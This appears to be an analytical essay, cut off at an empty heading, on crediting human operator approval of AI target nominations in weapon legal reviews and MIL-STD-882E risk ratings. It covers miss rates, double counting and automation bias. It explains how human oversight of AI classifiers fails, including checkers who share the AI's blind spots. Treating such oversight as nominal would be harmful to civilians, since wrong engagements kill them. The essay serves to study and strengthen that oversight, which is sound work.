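# Crediting Operator Confirmation in Weapon Accuracy Assessments

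## What it means to credit an operator's approval

Many weapon systems now use software to pick out possible targets, and a person approves each attack. In a typical sequence, a sensor such as the camera on a surveillance drone detects a vehicle at the side of a road. A classifier, the software that categorizes detected objects, labels the vehicle a missile launcher. An operator looks at the picture on a screen, perhaps compares it with an earlier image, and presses a key to approve the attack. A nearby aircraft then releases a weapon. The system worked if the vehicle was a launcher, but if it was a well-drilling truck with its mast folded down, the classifier mislabelled it and the operator failed to catch the error.

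The US military already works in roughly this way. Its Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built on Palantir software, uses computer-vision models to find possible targets in live satellite and drone video and marks each one with a yellow box on the user's screen. Human analysts remain responsible for reviewing and validating the labels, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). A user can then select a target, compare nearby aircraft or other strike assets by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result, all in one interface. US forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what they could have managed without it. CSIS describes the validation step as quick and straightforward but doesn't report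 how often the labels are wrong or how often analysts catch the errors, and both figures are needed to show that the analysts make the system more accurate.

### Nominations, confirmations and three rates

The label in the yellow box is a nomination, which is an object or person that the software proposes as a target. A confirmation is a person's approval of one nomination before anyone uses force. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, by the legal scholar Wolf (2025), describes the same step, in which an operator confirms or rejects the machine's classification, and distinguishes it from the steps before and after. Beforehand, people decide which class of people or things forces may lawfully attack and choose the features by which the software will recognise them. Afterwards, if nobody knows where the target is, someone has to find it. Mistakes can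 occur at any of these steps, but the operator can catch only those that are visible at the time of confirmation. For example, an operator who approves a named person for a target list on Monday has not checked whether the figure entering a house on Thursday is that person.

A nomination is wrong when the thing nominated is not a lawful target, even if its label is correct. Classifiers often rely on what Wolf calls proxy features, signs that accompany being a lawful target but are not the reason for it, such as a uniform. A soldier who has surrendered still wears one, so a classifier could correctly label that person a soldier and the nomination would still be wrong.

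Suppose the software makes 100 nominations and 10 of them are wrong, a wrong-nomination rate of 10 per cent. The operator rejects seven of the ten and approves three, an operator miss rate of 30 per cent. (Wolf instead uses the "detection rate", the share of wrong nominations that the operator rejects, which is 70 per cent here.) If the operator also approves all 90 correct nominations, 93 attacks go ahead and three of them are directed at something that is not a lawful target, a wrong-engagement share of about 3.2 per cent. Operators also reject some correct nominations. If this operator rejected ten of them, only 83 attacks would go ahead and the share would rise to about 3.6 per cent, even though the operator had approved no more wrong nominations than before.

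Test results for classifiers often give a false-positive rate, the share of non-targets wrongly flagged, instead of a wrong-nomination rate, the share of nominations that are wrong. The two can differ enough to invalidate an assessment. If a drone surveys 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them launchers, its classifier might flag 90 of the launchers and 2 per cent of the other 9,900 vehicles, which is 198. The false-positive rate is then 2 per cent, but 198 of the 288 nominations the operator sees are wrong, or almost 69 per cent. In an area where 1,000 of the 10,000 vehicles are launchers, the same software would flag 900 launchers and 180 other vehicles, and the wrong-nomination rate would drop to about 17 per cent. The wrong-nomination rate therefore depends on where the classifier is used as well as on the classifier itself, and a system can meet a requirement for "false positives below 3 per cent"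 even when most of its nominations are wrong.

Even careful writers switch between the two meanings of "false-positive rate". Wolf first defines it as the rate at which a method classifies non-targets as targets. Later, Wolf treats a 99 per cent probability that a nominated person is a target as a false-positive rate of 1 in 100, which is a proportion of nominations, not of non-targets.

### Who decides, and what they sign

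Two sets of officials have to judge whether such a system is good enough, and they answer different questions.

The legal reviewer asks whether armed forces can use the weapon lawfully. In the United States, an authorised attorney of the Department of Defense must review each intended acquisition of a weapon or weapon system. For weapons with autonomous functions, the department's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) also requires the review to address all applicable domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from the department's most senior officials, and lawyers complete a preliminary review of these weapons before formal development and another before fielding. The reviewer signs a legal opinion. Accuracy matters to that opinion because a weapon that cannot tell lawful targets from civilians well enough is unlawful,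 however useful it is.

The acquisition side asks whether the system meets its written requirement, which may include a figure for classification accuracy, and who will accept the risk that remains. Test results largely settle the first question. For the second, an official called the risk acceptance authority must formally accept the remaining risk before the programme exposes people to the hazard, and the rank of that official rises with the risk. A briefing from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA, 2014) quotes the Pentagon's interim acquisition instruction of November 2013, under which the component acquisition executive accepts high risks, an official at the level of program executive officer accepts serious ones, and the program manager accepts medium and low ones. AcqNotes' *Element 7 accept risk and document* reproduces a passage from the military's system safety standard,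 MIL-STD-882E, which requires a representative of the future users to formally concur before serious and high risks are accepted.

Under these rules, counting on the operator can change who signs off on a risk. If the operator's presence lowers an assessed risk from high to medium, the decision passes from the acquisition executive to the program manager, and the users' representative no longer has to concur.

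A signed risk acceptance is valid only for a given system configuration and for given operational parameters and environment, according to an earlier NDIA briefing from 2012. If the authority relied on an operator who had a minute for each nomination, a unit that later allows five seconds has arguably left the conditions that the authority accepted, though that will be hard to argue if nobody wrote the minute down. The 2013 list of officials may also be out of date for drones. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reported in July that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a direct reporting portfolio manager for unmanned systems.

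The lawyer and the acquisition official both accept that a weapon will sometimes err. The Department of Defense explains in its glossary that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It also lists human error and faulty human-machine interaction among the causes of failure. When an operator approves a wrong nomination, an assessor therefore has to count the mistake as a failure of the system.

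### The question

If an authority tolerates no more than five wrong engagements in 100, the classifier with ten wrong nominations in 100 fails when the weapon fires on its output alone. With the operator who approves three of those ten, the error rate falls to 3.2 per cent and the system passes. The general question is whether a reviewer or an acquisition authority who would reject a classifier at a given error rate may accept it because a person approves each engagement.

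A credit is an allowance for the operator's approval. It can be a lower assessed risk for the whole system or a lower accuracy requirement set for the classifier at the start. Either way, its validity depends on the operator's actual miss rate. If the operator in the example approves six of the ten wrong nominations instead of three, 6.25 per cent of the approved nominations are wrong, and the authority has accepted a system that exceeds its own limit.

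Wolf's analysis allows for crediting an operator's approval. Wolf would weigh the software's errors "together with human operators with their rate of detecting false positives" when deciding whether a method of attack distinguishes well enough between lawful targets and civilian objects. In Wolf's view, an extremely high error rate may make the attack indiscriminate if the operator does not correct it. Because the test depends on that correction, a state could not apply it knowing only that an operator was present.

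Developers can reasonably want credit for an operator's approval because a stricter classifier misses more real targets. In one of Wolf's illustrations, software that nominates only people who match every feature of a profile is wrong once in 100 nominations but misses half of the real targets. If the software requires a match on only 90 per cent of the features, it finds more real targets but also nominates more civilians. An operator who can catch the additional errors lets the military keep most of the additional targets, but if the operator cannot, civilians suffer the harm.

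### Requiring a check and crediting it

A rule that a person must approve each engagement does not by itself justify any credit. States have reasons for such a rule that do not depend on accuracy, such as assigning responsibility. In a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon places responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool on "the human operator and the chain of command". An operator can bear that responsibility in full and still approve every wrong nomination. A reviewer can also require the approval but give it zero credit, so that the classifier must pass without it and any errors the operator catches add to safety.

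A reviewer also should not assume that the approval is there because policy requires it. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 version of the US directive did not require a "human in the loop".

A required check may do little to filter out mistaken targets, as one reported case shows. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* described Lavender, an Israeli system that rates residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 according to how likely they are to be operatives of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The factual basis of the report is in dispute, and Wolf uses it only as an illustration. According to the magazine, the operator checked only that a person was male before adding him to the target list. That check would satisfy a rule that a human must approve every target. At best, it would stop every woman the software had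 nominated by mistake, but the operator miss rate for wrongly nominated men would be 100 per cent.

The case also shows why a credit has to specify what the operator does. Wolf describes two kinds of check. In a "plausibility test", the operator looks at some of the data the software has already used and judges whether the result looks right. In the other kind, the operator checks for a feature the software has not used, as in the Lavender report. The second kind can catch only the errors that the added feature reveals, so it will catch very few if almost every wrongly nominated person shares that feature with the real targets.

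A weapon that needs an operator's approval does not fire if the operator does nothing, whereas one that the operator can only veto does, so a right of veto is not equivalent to confirmation. Specialists call the first arrangement a human "in the loop" and the second a human "on the loop", and these roughly match the US categories of semi-autonomous and operator-supervised autonomous weapons. If the operator is distracted for ten seconds, the first system may lose the chance to attack a target, while the second may let a wrong nomination through. A miss rate measured under one arrangement is therefore no guide to the other.

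The same hardware can operate with or without a requirement for operator approval. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drones, which the US company Anduril marketed with an operator "on the loop" who could intervene. Anduril's chief executive, however, said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision to engage or abort. The article attributes this to both system design and standard operating procedure. To the extent that the approval depends on procedure, a new procedure can remove it, and any credit for it should then end.

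Finally, the classifier may sit inside a weapon or inside a decision-support system, software that informs or recommends a decision on force but does not itself release a weapon. Maven is a decision-support system, and so is Lavender as the magazine described it. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, class target-nominating software as decision support and observe that it can make the same mistakes as a tool for processing intelligence, with graver consequences because of what people do with the output. Official scrutiny may differ too. The US directive on autonomy covers only weapon systems, and the US rule on legal review applies to "weapons or weapons systems", so a classifier that gets a lawyer's review inside a missile might get none in a targeting application. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close that gap by treating the software that fuses sensor feeds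 and selects targets as a weapon system. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The operator's approval is most likely to be credited without examination in decision-support systems, because a human decision is part of their definition and a programme can point to that decision without measuring what it achieves.

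## How the credit is calculated and how it can be counted twice

Developers who want credit for an operator's approval can appeal to defence in depth, the principle of using several safeguards so that one can stop what another lets through. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, compares the defences of a high-technology system to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that keep opening, shutting and moving. An accident usually happens only when the holes in many slices line up for a moment. Some slices are equipment, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, and others are people, such as pilots, surgeons and control-room operators.

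A classifier and an operator act as two safeguards. A wrong engagement requires both to fail, so the pair can be good even if neither is perfect. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, uses this reasoning to argue against rejecting a machine for its accuracy alone. In Radpour's example, an AI assistant and a researcher both look for laboratory hazards. If the researcher overlooks 20 per cent of hazards, the assistant overlooks 40 per cent, and their lapses are unrelated, both will miss only 8 per cent. An assistant too weak to work alone has then cut the missed hazards by more than half. Radpour also cites clinical research in which AI support for doctors cut diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 per cent.

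A military operator may also have information that the software lacks. In the earlier example of the mislabelled well-drilling truck, the operator may have heard that an aid agency is drilling along that road, or may be able to get a radar image. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of how engineers use backups, describes how US Navy navigators fix a ship's position from satellite data and again from bearings on landmarks. They can be confident when the two agree because the information comes from separate sources. People can also improvise when something fails in a way that no designer foresaw, as the Apollo 13 astronauts did.

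Some evidence also suggests that people and classifiers make mistakes in different cases. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, cites experiments with images that researchers had altered to fool recognition software. The alterations measurably affected human observers only under severe time limits, and even then much less than they affected software. This result is more encouraging for an operator who has a minute to look than for one who has two seconds.

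All of this supports having an operator. Whether the operator justifies a less accurate classifier depends on numbers.

### The formula

Let e stand for the wrong-nomination rate, m for the operator miss rate and r for the share of valid nominations that operators reject. Wrong approvals then make up em of all nominations, and valid approvals make up (1 − e)(1 − r). Dividing the wrong approvals by all the approvals gives the wrong-engagement share:

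wrong-engagement share = em / [em + (1 − e)(1 − r)]

The values of e, m and r in the examples that follow are illustrative. Only experiments can show what real operators miss.

Let e be 0.10 and r be 0.05. An operator with m = 0.10, who approves one wrong nomination in ten, lowers the share to about 1.2 per cent. With m = 0.80 the share is about 8.6 per cent, more than seven times as high, although the software is the same and a person still approves every engagement. With m = 1 the share is 10.5 per cent, slightly worse than with no operator, because the operator has rejected some valid nominations and approved all the wrong ones. The check lowers the share only if m is smaller than 1 − r, which means the operator must be more likely to reject a wrong nomination than a valid one.

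An authority that has set a ceiling on the share, c, can turn the formula round and ask how good the operator needs to be:

largest acceptable m = [c / (1 − c)] × (1 − e)(1 − r) / e

With a ceiling of 2 per cent and the same e and r, m must be no higher than about 0.17, so the operator has to catch roughly 83 of every 100 wrong nominations. The requirement becomes much harder to meet as the classifier gets worse:

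| Wrong-nomination rate (e) | Largest operator miss rate (m) under a 2% ceiling, with r = 0.05 (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.37 |
| 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.69 | 0.009 |

An e of 0.69 is high, but it is the rate in the earlier drone survey, where launchers were rare. The operator there would have to catch more than 99 of every 100 wrong nominations. Where launchers are ten times as common, the same software has an e of about 0.17, and an m of just under 0.10 would be enough. A credit that is sound in one theatre can therefore fail in another, even with the same software and operator.

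### Adding a check and relaxing the classifier

The arguments for adding an operator to a classifier do not settle whether to accept a worse classifier because there is an operator.

With a strict classifier (e = 0.02), a weapon that fires on the software's output alone makes 20 wrong engagements per 1,000 nominations. Adding an operator with m = 0.6, who catches 40% of the errors, reduces that number to 12. But if the programme then accepts e = 0.10 because it has an operator, the same operator approves 60 wrong nominations per 1,000. This is five times as many as with the strict classifier and the operator, and three times as many as with the strict classifier alone.

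The relaxed classifier and its operator do at least as well as the strict classifier alone only if m is no higher than 0.02 / 0.10, or 0.2. If m is higher, the programme has made the system worse by relying on the operator. Downer reports that critics of redundancy, the practice of providing backups, make a similar distinction. They object to how engineers and regulators use backups in calculations, and rarely to the backups themselves.

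Counting errors per 1,000 nominations also understates the harm, because a less demanding classifier usually makes more nominations. Suppose both versions survey the same vehicles. The strict version makes 500 nominations, 10 of them wrong, and the relaxed version makes 1,000, 100 of them wrong. The relaxed version finds 900 real targets instead of 490, which is why a commander would want it. But with m = 0.6, the operator approves 60 wrong nominations instead of 6. A reviewer may still accept the trade, but should see both numbers first.

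Also, m may not stay at 0.6. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied how to assess a system in which a person reads breast X-rays using software that marks suspicious features. They warn that a change in how often the machine fails may change how much its users depend on it. This could help the case for a credit, since operators who meet an error in every tenth nomination may stay more alert than operators who meet one in fifty. But the extra nominations may also leave operators half as much time for each. A miss rate measured with the strict classifier is therefore weak evidence of the miss rate with the relaxed one.

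### Counting one check twice

Double counting means treating one protective effect as two. Some well-documented cases come from fuel depots. After the explosion at the Buncefield depot in England in 2005, companies that store petrol and similar fuels sent the British safety regulator their calculations of the risk from an overflowing tank. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) covers 15 of these calculations, seven of them in detail. In LOPA, an analyst estimates how often something will go wrong, then multiplies that frequency by the probability that each layer of protection fails and by other factors, such as the chance that the fuel ignites.

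One company listed an operator's failure to monitor the tank as something that could go wrong 0.05 times a year, and listed failures of the tank gauge separately. It then claimed the gauge's alarm and the operator's response as a layer of protection. But a broken gauge may raise no alarm, and the person who should respond may be the one who wasn't watching the tank. The company also multiplied in factors of 0.2 for staff training and 0.5 for its fire alarm and emergency procedures, which together make the risk look ten times smaller. The reviewers said both factors should be removed.

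Other companies used low staffing twice, once to reduce the chance that anyone would be near the spill and again to reduce the chance that someone would die. Chambers and colleagues worked from the companies' paperwork and acknowledged that some of their own comments might be wrong about a particular site, but they still concluded that most of the studies needed significant improvement.

A weapon programme could make the same kinds of mistake. For example, a trial might score the classifier after operators have already removed some of its errors. Suppose e = 0.10, m = 0.5 and r = 0. Out of 1,000 nominations, 100 are wrong and operators reject 50 of those. The engagement log then contains 950 entries, of which 50, or 5.3 per cent, are wrong. This is the true wrong-engagement share for the software and operators together. An analyst who mistakes it for the classifier's own error rate, and then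 assumes operators will catch 50 per cent of those errors, will claim a share of 2.7 per cent. If the ceiling is 3 per cent, the system will pass when it should fail.

Scoring every nomination before anyone has confirmed or rejected it prevents this mistake. The mistake is possible in principle for weapons but has not been documented, though the company that counted its operator both as a source of failure and as a protection against failure did something closely related. A programme that relies on field data may be especially prone to the mistake, since a unit is likely to keep better records of its strikes than of the nominations it rejected.

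#### Judging from the machine's own label

Double counting can also happen when the machine's output influences the operator, because the operator's approval is then not a fully independent check. Suppose that operators who see only the image approve 20 per cent of wrong nominations. In the field, the image arrives with a box round the vehicle, the word "launcher" and a confidence score, and half the time the operators accept the label without really looking. Their miss rate is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.6. With e = 0.10, an assessor who relies on the test with bare images expects 20 wrong approvals per 1,000 nominations, but the true number is 60.

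The X-ray study compares two ways of working. A reader can examine the film alone and look at the software's marks afterwards, or look at both together. Examining the film alone first better protects the reader's judgement and is what the software's designers intended. But Strigini and colleagues found no assurance that readers would keep to this order, even if instructed to, and proposed a more general model in which the machine's output can affect any part of the reader's work. If targeting software draws a box round a vehicle before anyone has looked at it, an independent first look is no longer possible.

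Ghanem, writing about AI models that create, defend and test software, proposes a way to measure the dependence. Testers plant some errors that did not come from the machine and record how many the checker misses. They then divide the checker's miss rate on the machine's own errors by its miss rate on the planted ones. A ratio of 1 means that the checker and the machine fail independently. If operators miss 20 per cent of planted errors and 60 per cent of the classifier's own, the ratio is 3, and a risk estimate based on the planted errors is too low by a factor of three. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), which discusses AI systems that review AI-written code, describes the worst case. When two checkers share the same blind spots, the chance that both miss an error approaches the chance that a single checker misses it, so the second checker catches almost no additional errors.

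People can share a classifier's blind spots without seeing its label. If the analysts who labelled the training images also wrote the recognition guide for operators, a mistaken belief about what a launcher looks like will end up in both. Downer describes an airliner whose separate engines failed because the same maintenance staff had refitted the oil lines on all three and left out the same seals each time.

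The evidence here is mostly of dependence between the operator's errors and the system's. Ghanem cites a controlled study in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to think it secure. Examples of multiplying the error rates anyway are also easy to find. Radpour calls uncritical deference to wrong AI output the most dangerous situation, but still obtains the 8 per cent figure by multiplying the two miss rates as if they were independent. Smith (2018), in *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)*, does something similar with an assumed operator error rate of 1 in 1,000. Neither Radpour nor Smith shows that a real weapon passed its assessment this way.

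An operator who sees only a label and a score has no basis for disagreeing with them. A better screen could restore some independence, for instance by showing the raw image and a second source before the label. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently, and recommends access to the primary evidence.

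#### One approval, several assessments

A programme can credit the operator twice, once to justify less testing and again to lower the calculated risk, if different offices each account for the operator without knowing that the others have. The software team may argue for lighter testing because a person verifies the output, and Smith notes that adding operator verification can reduce the scrutiny that US rules require. Suppose that full testing would have kept e at 0.05 and that lighter testing lets it rise to 0.10. If the team assessing the overall risk still uses 0.05 and applies an operator with m = 0.4, it reports 20 wrong approvals per 1,000 nominations when the true number is 40.

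Two offices can sometimes rely on the same approval without error. A lawyer and an acquisition official can both take into account that the operator catches 60 per cent of wrong nominations, as long as they are assessing the same system with the same value of e. It is an error when one office's allowance changes a figure that another office assumes is unchanged. Each office's reasoning can look sound on its own, so finding the error requires comparing the assessments. Fuel companies made a documented version of this error when they used low staffing to reduce several factors in one calculation. In separate assessments of a weapon, the error remains only a logical possibility.

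#### Testers and operators who rely on each other

Testers and operators can count on the same protection twice, even if no number enters a calculation twice, when each group relaxes its own checks because it relies on the other's. For example, testers might accept e = 0.10 because they expect operators to catch 80 per cent of the errors, which would leave 20 wrong approvals per 1,000 nominations. If the operators look less carefully because they know the system has passed its tests, and catch only 20 per cent of the errors, there will be 80 wrong approvals.

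The political scientist Scott Sagan raised a related worry about nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, written after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He argued that adding guards can increase the risk they were hired to reduce, partly because of "social shirking", in which people do less because they expect others to make up for it. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system as the number of guards grew, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including social shirking. A simulation can show that the mechanism is plausible, but not how often it occurs. Neither paper documents it in weapons testing.

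### Why averages mislead

Even if a programme measures both the classifier and the operators properly and counts each once, multiplying the two averages can give the wrong answer, because the scenes that confuse the software may be the ones that confuse people.

Let half of the nominations come from easy scenes, such as a lone vehicle on open ground, and half from cluttered ones, such as vehicles parked among buildings. In easy scenes e is 0.02 and m is 0.1. In cluttered scenes e is 0.18 and m is 0.7. The average e is 0.10 and the average m is 0.4, which suggests that 4 per cent of nominations end in a wrong approval. Counting them scene by scene gives 6.4 per cent:

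| Scenes | Nominations | Wrong nominations | Operator miss rate | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Cluttered | 500 | 90 | 0.7 | 63 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | | 64 |

The missing 2.4 percentage points are the covariance of e and m, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together:

wrong approvals per nomination = average e × average m + covariance of e and m

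In this example, each kind of scene differs from the average e by 0.08 and from the average m by 0.3, in the same direction both times, so the covariance is 0.08 × 0.3, or 0.024. Strigini and colleagues give the same relation for a reader and a machine that both look for signs of cancer, and Ghanem gives it for software and its testers. Multiplying the averages is correct only when the covariance is zero.

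The covariance can also be negative, and then defence in depth works better than one would expect from the averages. If the two miss rates are swapped, so that operators miss 70 per cent of the errors in easy scenes and 10 per cent in cluttered ones, the averages stay the same but wrong approvals fall to 1.6 per cent of nominations. An operator with a second source might come close to this if the source helps most where the classifier does badly. Two programmes could therefore report the same classifier accuracy and the same average operator miss rate while one approves four times as many wrong nominations as the other.

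In practice the covariance may well be positive, because dust, distance, shadow and partial cover make an image harder for both software and people to read. An enemy may also build decoys to fool both. Evidence from other fields points the same way. Ghanem recounts an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. In 1982 a Boeing 747 flew through volcanic ash near Jakarta and lost all four engines, even though the engines were physically separate. According to Downer, the industry had considered the loss of all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault.

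The Swiss cheese metaphor can hide this problem. As *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes it, the holes open and close at random and line up by chance. Multiplying would be reasonable if that were literally true, but Reason's own article states that mishaps are "far from being random" and that the same circumstances can provoke similar errors in different people. A reviewer can accept Reason's case for layers without accepting the multiplication.

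The measured miss rate also depends on how a trial samples its scenes. In the example, testers would find the average miss rate of 0.4 if they showed operators equal numbers of wrong nominations from easy and cluttered scenes. But 90 of every 100 errors the classifier makes come from cluttered scenes. If the testers had used the classifier's own errors in their natural proportions, they would have measured a miss rate of 0.64, and 0.10 × 0.64 gives the correct 6.4 per cent. The formula for the wrong-engagement share is therefore sound, provided that m describes the errors this classifier makes, in the scenes where it will make them.

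The result depends on the mix of scenes. If the force moves to a city and 80 per cent of nominations come from cluttered scenes, wrong approvals rise to about 10 per cent of nominations, even with the same software and equally skilled operators. Strigini and colleagues showed a similar shift in missed cancers, using hypothetical but realistic figures. In a trial where 20 per cent of cases were difficult, the reader and the machine together missed 23.5 per cent of cancers. In the field, where only 10 per cent of cases were difficult, they missed 18.9 per cent. That trial overstated the error rate in the field, but a weapon trial on an open range would understate it.

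The same calculation shows that improving the classifier helps most on difficult cases. When Strigini and colleagues reduced the machine's failures tenfold on easy cases, the overall miss rate in the field fell only from 18.9 to 18.7 per cent, because readers did almost as well on those cases without the machine's help. A tenfold reduction on difficult cases lowered it to 17.1 per cent, even though such cases were rare. In the targeting example, halving the classifier's errors in easy scenes would prevent one wrong approval in every 2,000 nominations, while halving them in cluttered scenes would prevent 63. A programme that relaxes its accuracy requirement for all scenes therefore loses accuracy in the cluttered ones, where its operators are least able to compensate.

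Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, recommend breaking accuracy down by type of case and comparing the test data with the environment where people will use the system. They also suggest watching for unusual patterns in what operators accept. For a weapon, the first two recommendations would mean separate values of e and m for each kind of scene, and a record of how often the unit expects to meet each kind.

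A weapon programme can also avoid most of the multiplication by testing the software and the operators together and counting the wrong approvals. Aviation engineers often cannot test whole systems this way because, as Downer explains, regulators want critical systems to fail no more than once in a billion hours, and no test can run long enough to show that. Engineers therefore test the parts and multiply the results. A ceiling of 2 per cent is far easier to check. About 150 approved engagements in a realistic trial, with none of them wrong, would show with 95 per cent confidence that the share of approvals that are wrong is below the ceiling in conditions like those of the trial.

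## How military safety standards grant the credit

US weapon programmes assess the risk of accidents under the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, which sets out a common method for finding hazards, rating them and reducing them. The standard contains neither e nor m, but it gives credit for an operator's role in two places. A required human action can lower the assessed probability of an accident, which may change who can accept the risk. It can also reduce the amount of software analysis that a programme must carry out.

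### Rating the risk

An assessor first rates severity, the harm the hazard could do, as catastrophic, critical, marginal or negligible. A hazard is catastrophic if it could kill one person, and critical if it could leave someone with a permanent partial disability or put three people in hospital. A wrong engagement will nearly always be rated catastrophic because it could kill someone, such as the driver of a well-drilling truck.

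The assessor then rates probability on a scale from frequent to improbable. The levels are mostly defined in words. "Occasional" means likely to occur sometime in the life of an item, and "remote" means unlikely but possible. Programmes may attach documented numbers to these words. A sixth level, "eliminated", is for hazards that no longer exist, and training, doctrine or warnings cannot move a hazard to that level.

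Severity and probability together give the risk level. For a hazard that could kill, the levels are as follows, with the officials taken from the Pentagon's 2013 list:

| Probability | Risk level | Who accepts the risk | Must the users' representative concur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, probable or occasional | High | Component acquisition executive | Yes |
| Remote | Serious | Official at program executive officer level | Yes |
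| Improbable | Medium | Program manager | No |

Under the standard, a hazard that could cause death is never rated as low risk. But a high rating does not prohibit a system, because the standard defines acceptable risk as whatever risk the appropriate official will accept without further mitigation.

The operator affects this rating by changing the probability of the hazard. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide to applying the standard, notes that later changes to a hazard's rating will probably reduce only its probability. The severity of a strike that kills a truck driver is the same whether or not an operator approved it.

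Suppose a programme counts probability per nomination and draws the line between occasional and remote at 1 in 1,000. With e = 0.10 and m = 0.20, 20 in 1,000 nominations end in a wrong approval and the risk is high. With m = 0.02, the rate falls to 2 in 1,000, but the risk is still high. It falls to serious only when m drops below 0.01, which means operators would have to catch more than 99 per cent of wrong nominations. An assessor who simply assumes that operators err once in 1,000 times will calculate 1 wrong approval in 10,000 nominations and rate the risk as serious.

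Even that result depends on counting per nomination, but the standard's descriptions refer to the life of an item. If a system makes 1,000 nominations in its life, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in a wrong approval, the chance of at least one wrong approval is almost 10 per cent. On the same numerical scale, the risk is high again. A reviewer should therefore check which unit the programme used before judging how good its operators are.

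### The software control categories

The rules for software work differently because, according to the standard, engineers can't estimate the failure probability of a software function from historical data as they can for hardware. Programmes instead classify software by how much control it has over dangerous equipment. The category and the severity together give a criticality index, which sets the "level of rigor", the minimum analysis and testing that the programme must do. For a hazard that could kill, the rules are:

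| Software control category | Role of the software | Index | Required analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware with no possibility of safe detection and intervention | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
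| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a "control entity" must complete, or generates safety-critical information for critical decisions, with redundant and independent safeguards | 2 | Requirements, architecture and design |
| 4. Influential | Generates safety-related information for an operator's decisions, but no operator action is needed to avoid a mishap | 3 | Requirements and architecture |
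| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over dangerous hardware and supplies no safety-significant information | 5 | None |

A programme that moves its software from category 1 to category 3 no longer has to analyse the code, and if it moves to category 4, it no longer has to analyse the detailed design either. Moving from category 1 to category 2 removes the requirement to analyse the code when the worst outcome is critical, such as a permanent partial disability, but removes no requirements when someone could die.

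The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities define severity here as the unmitigated consequence of a failure, so a programme can't argue that a wrong nomination is less severe because an operator will probably stop it. Operator confirmation can lower the index only by changing the category.

The category also affects what happens when a programme leaves the work unfinished. A programme that does not complete the tasks for index 1 must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The default is serious for index 2 and medium for index 3. The program manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or seek acceptance of the risk. Under the 2013 list, a manager who stops before analysing the software's requirements would need the acquisition executive to accept the risk in category 1, but could accept it personally in category 4, even if the software were identical.

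Losing the code analysis may matter less than it sounds for an image classifier, because the classifier's behaviour depends heavily on its training data and the values it learned from them. The code may look correct even when the classifier confuses drilling trucks with launchers. In-depth safety testing, which indices 1, 2 and 3 all require, is more likely to reveal the confusion. The category determines how thoroughly a programme must look for problems in its software, but none of the tasks sets a maximum wrong-nomination rate.

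### Whether an approval is enough for category 3

A system that needs an operator's approval seems to meet part of the definition of category 3, because the software proposes an attack and a person completes the command. The definition also requires redundant, independent mechanisms for each hazardous condition. It assumes that the system will detect and announce faults, and that there are redundant sources of safety-significant information.

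Suppose the classifier labels the drilling truck a launcher with 96 per cent confidence. Nothing has broken, so no alarm sounds. The operator looks at the same video the classifier used and approves the attack. This system has one source of information and one check, and neither has detected a fault. It might meet the definition if it also compared the video with a radar image and blocked attacks on vehicles registered to aid agencies. With only the operator's approval, category 2 seems to fit better, and it requires the full code analysis for a hazard that could kill.

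The standard's terminology points to category 3 or higher for a decision-support system whose information could lead to a death. It calls such information "safety-critical", while category 4 refers to "safety-related" information, a term the standard elsewhere reserves for marginal or negligible consequences. A programme could still argue for category 4 because the software only informs an operator, and nobody needs to act to avoid an accident if no weapon fires without the operator. The wording of the category 4 definition can support that argument. The standard is also not entirely consistent, since its matrix provides an index for category 4 software with catastrophic consequences.

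A category can also become outdated. Software that sorts surveillance video for an archive might reasonably start in category 5. If a force later connects it to a tool that assigns aircraft to targets, its output can help to kill someone. The standard recommends re-evaluating the categories when older software joins a larger system of systems. A programme that skips this step may keep the low category it assigned before the software had any link to weapons.

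#### Where operators rank among safeguards

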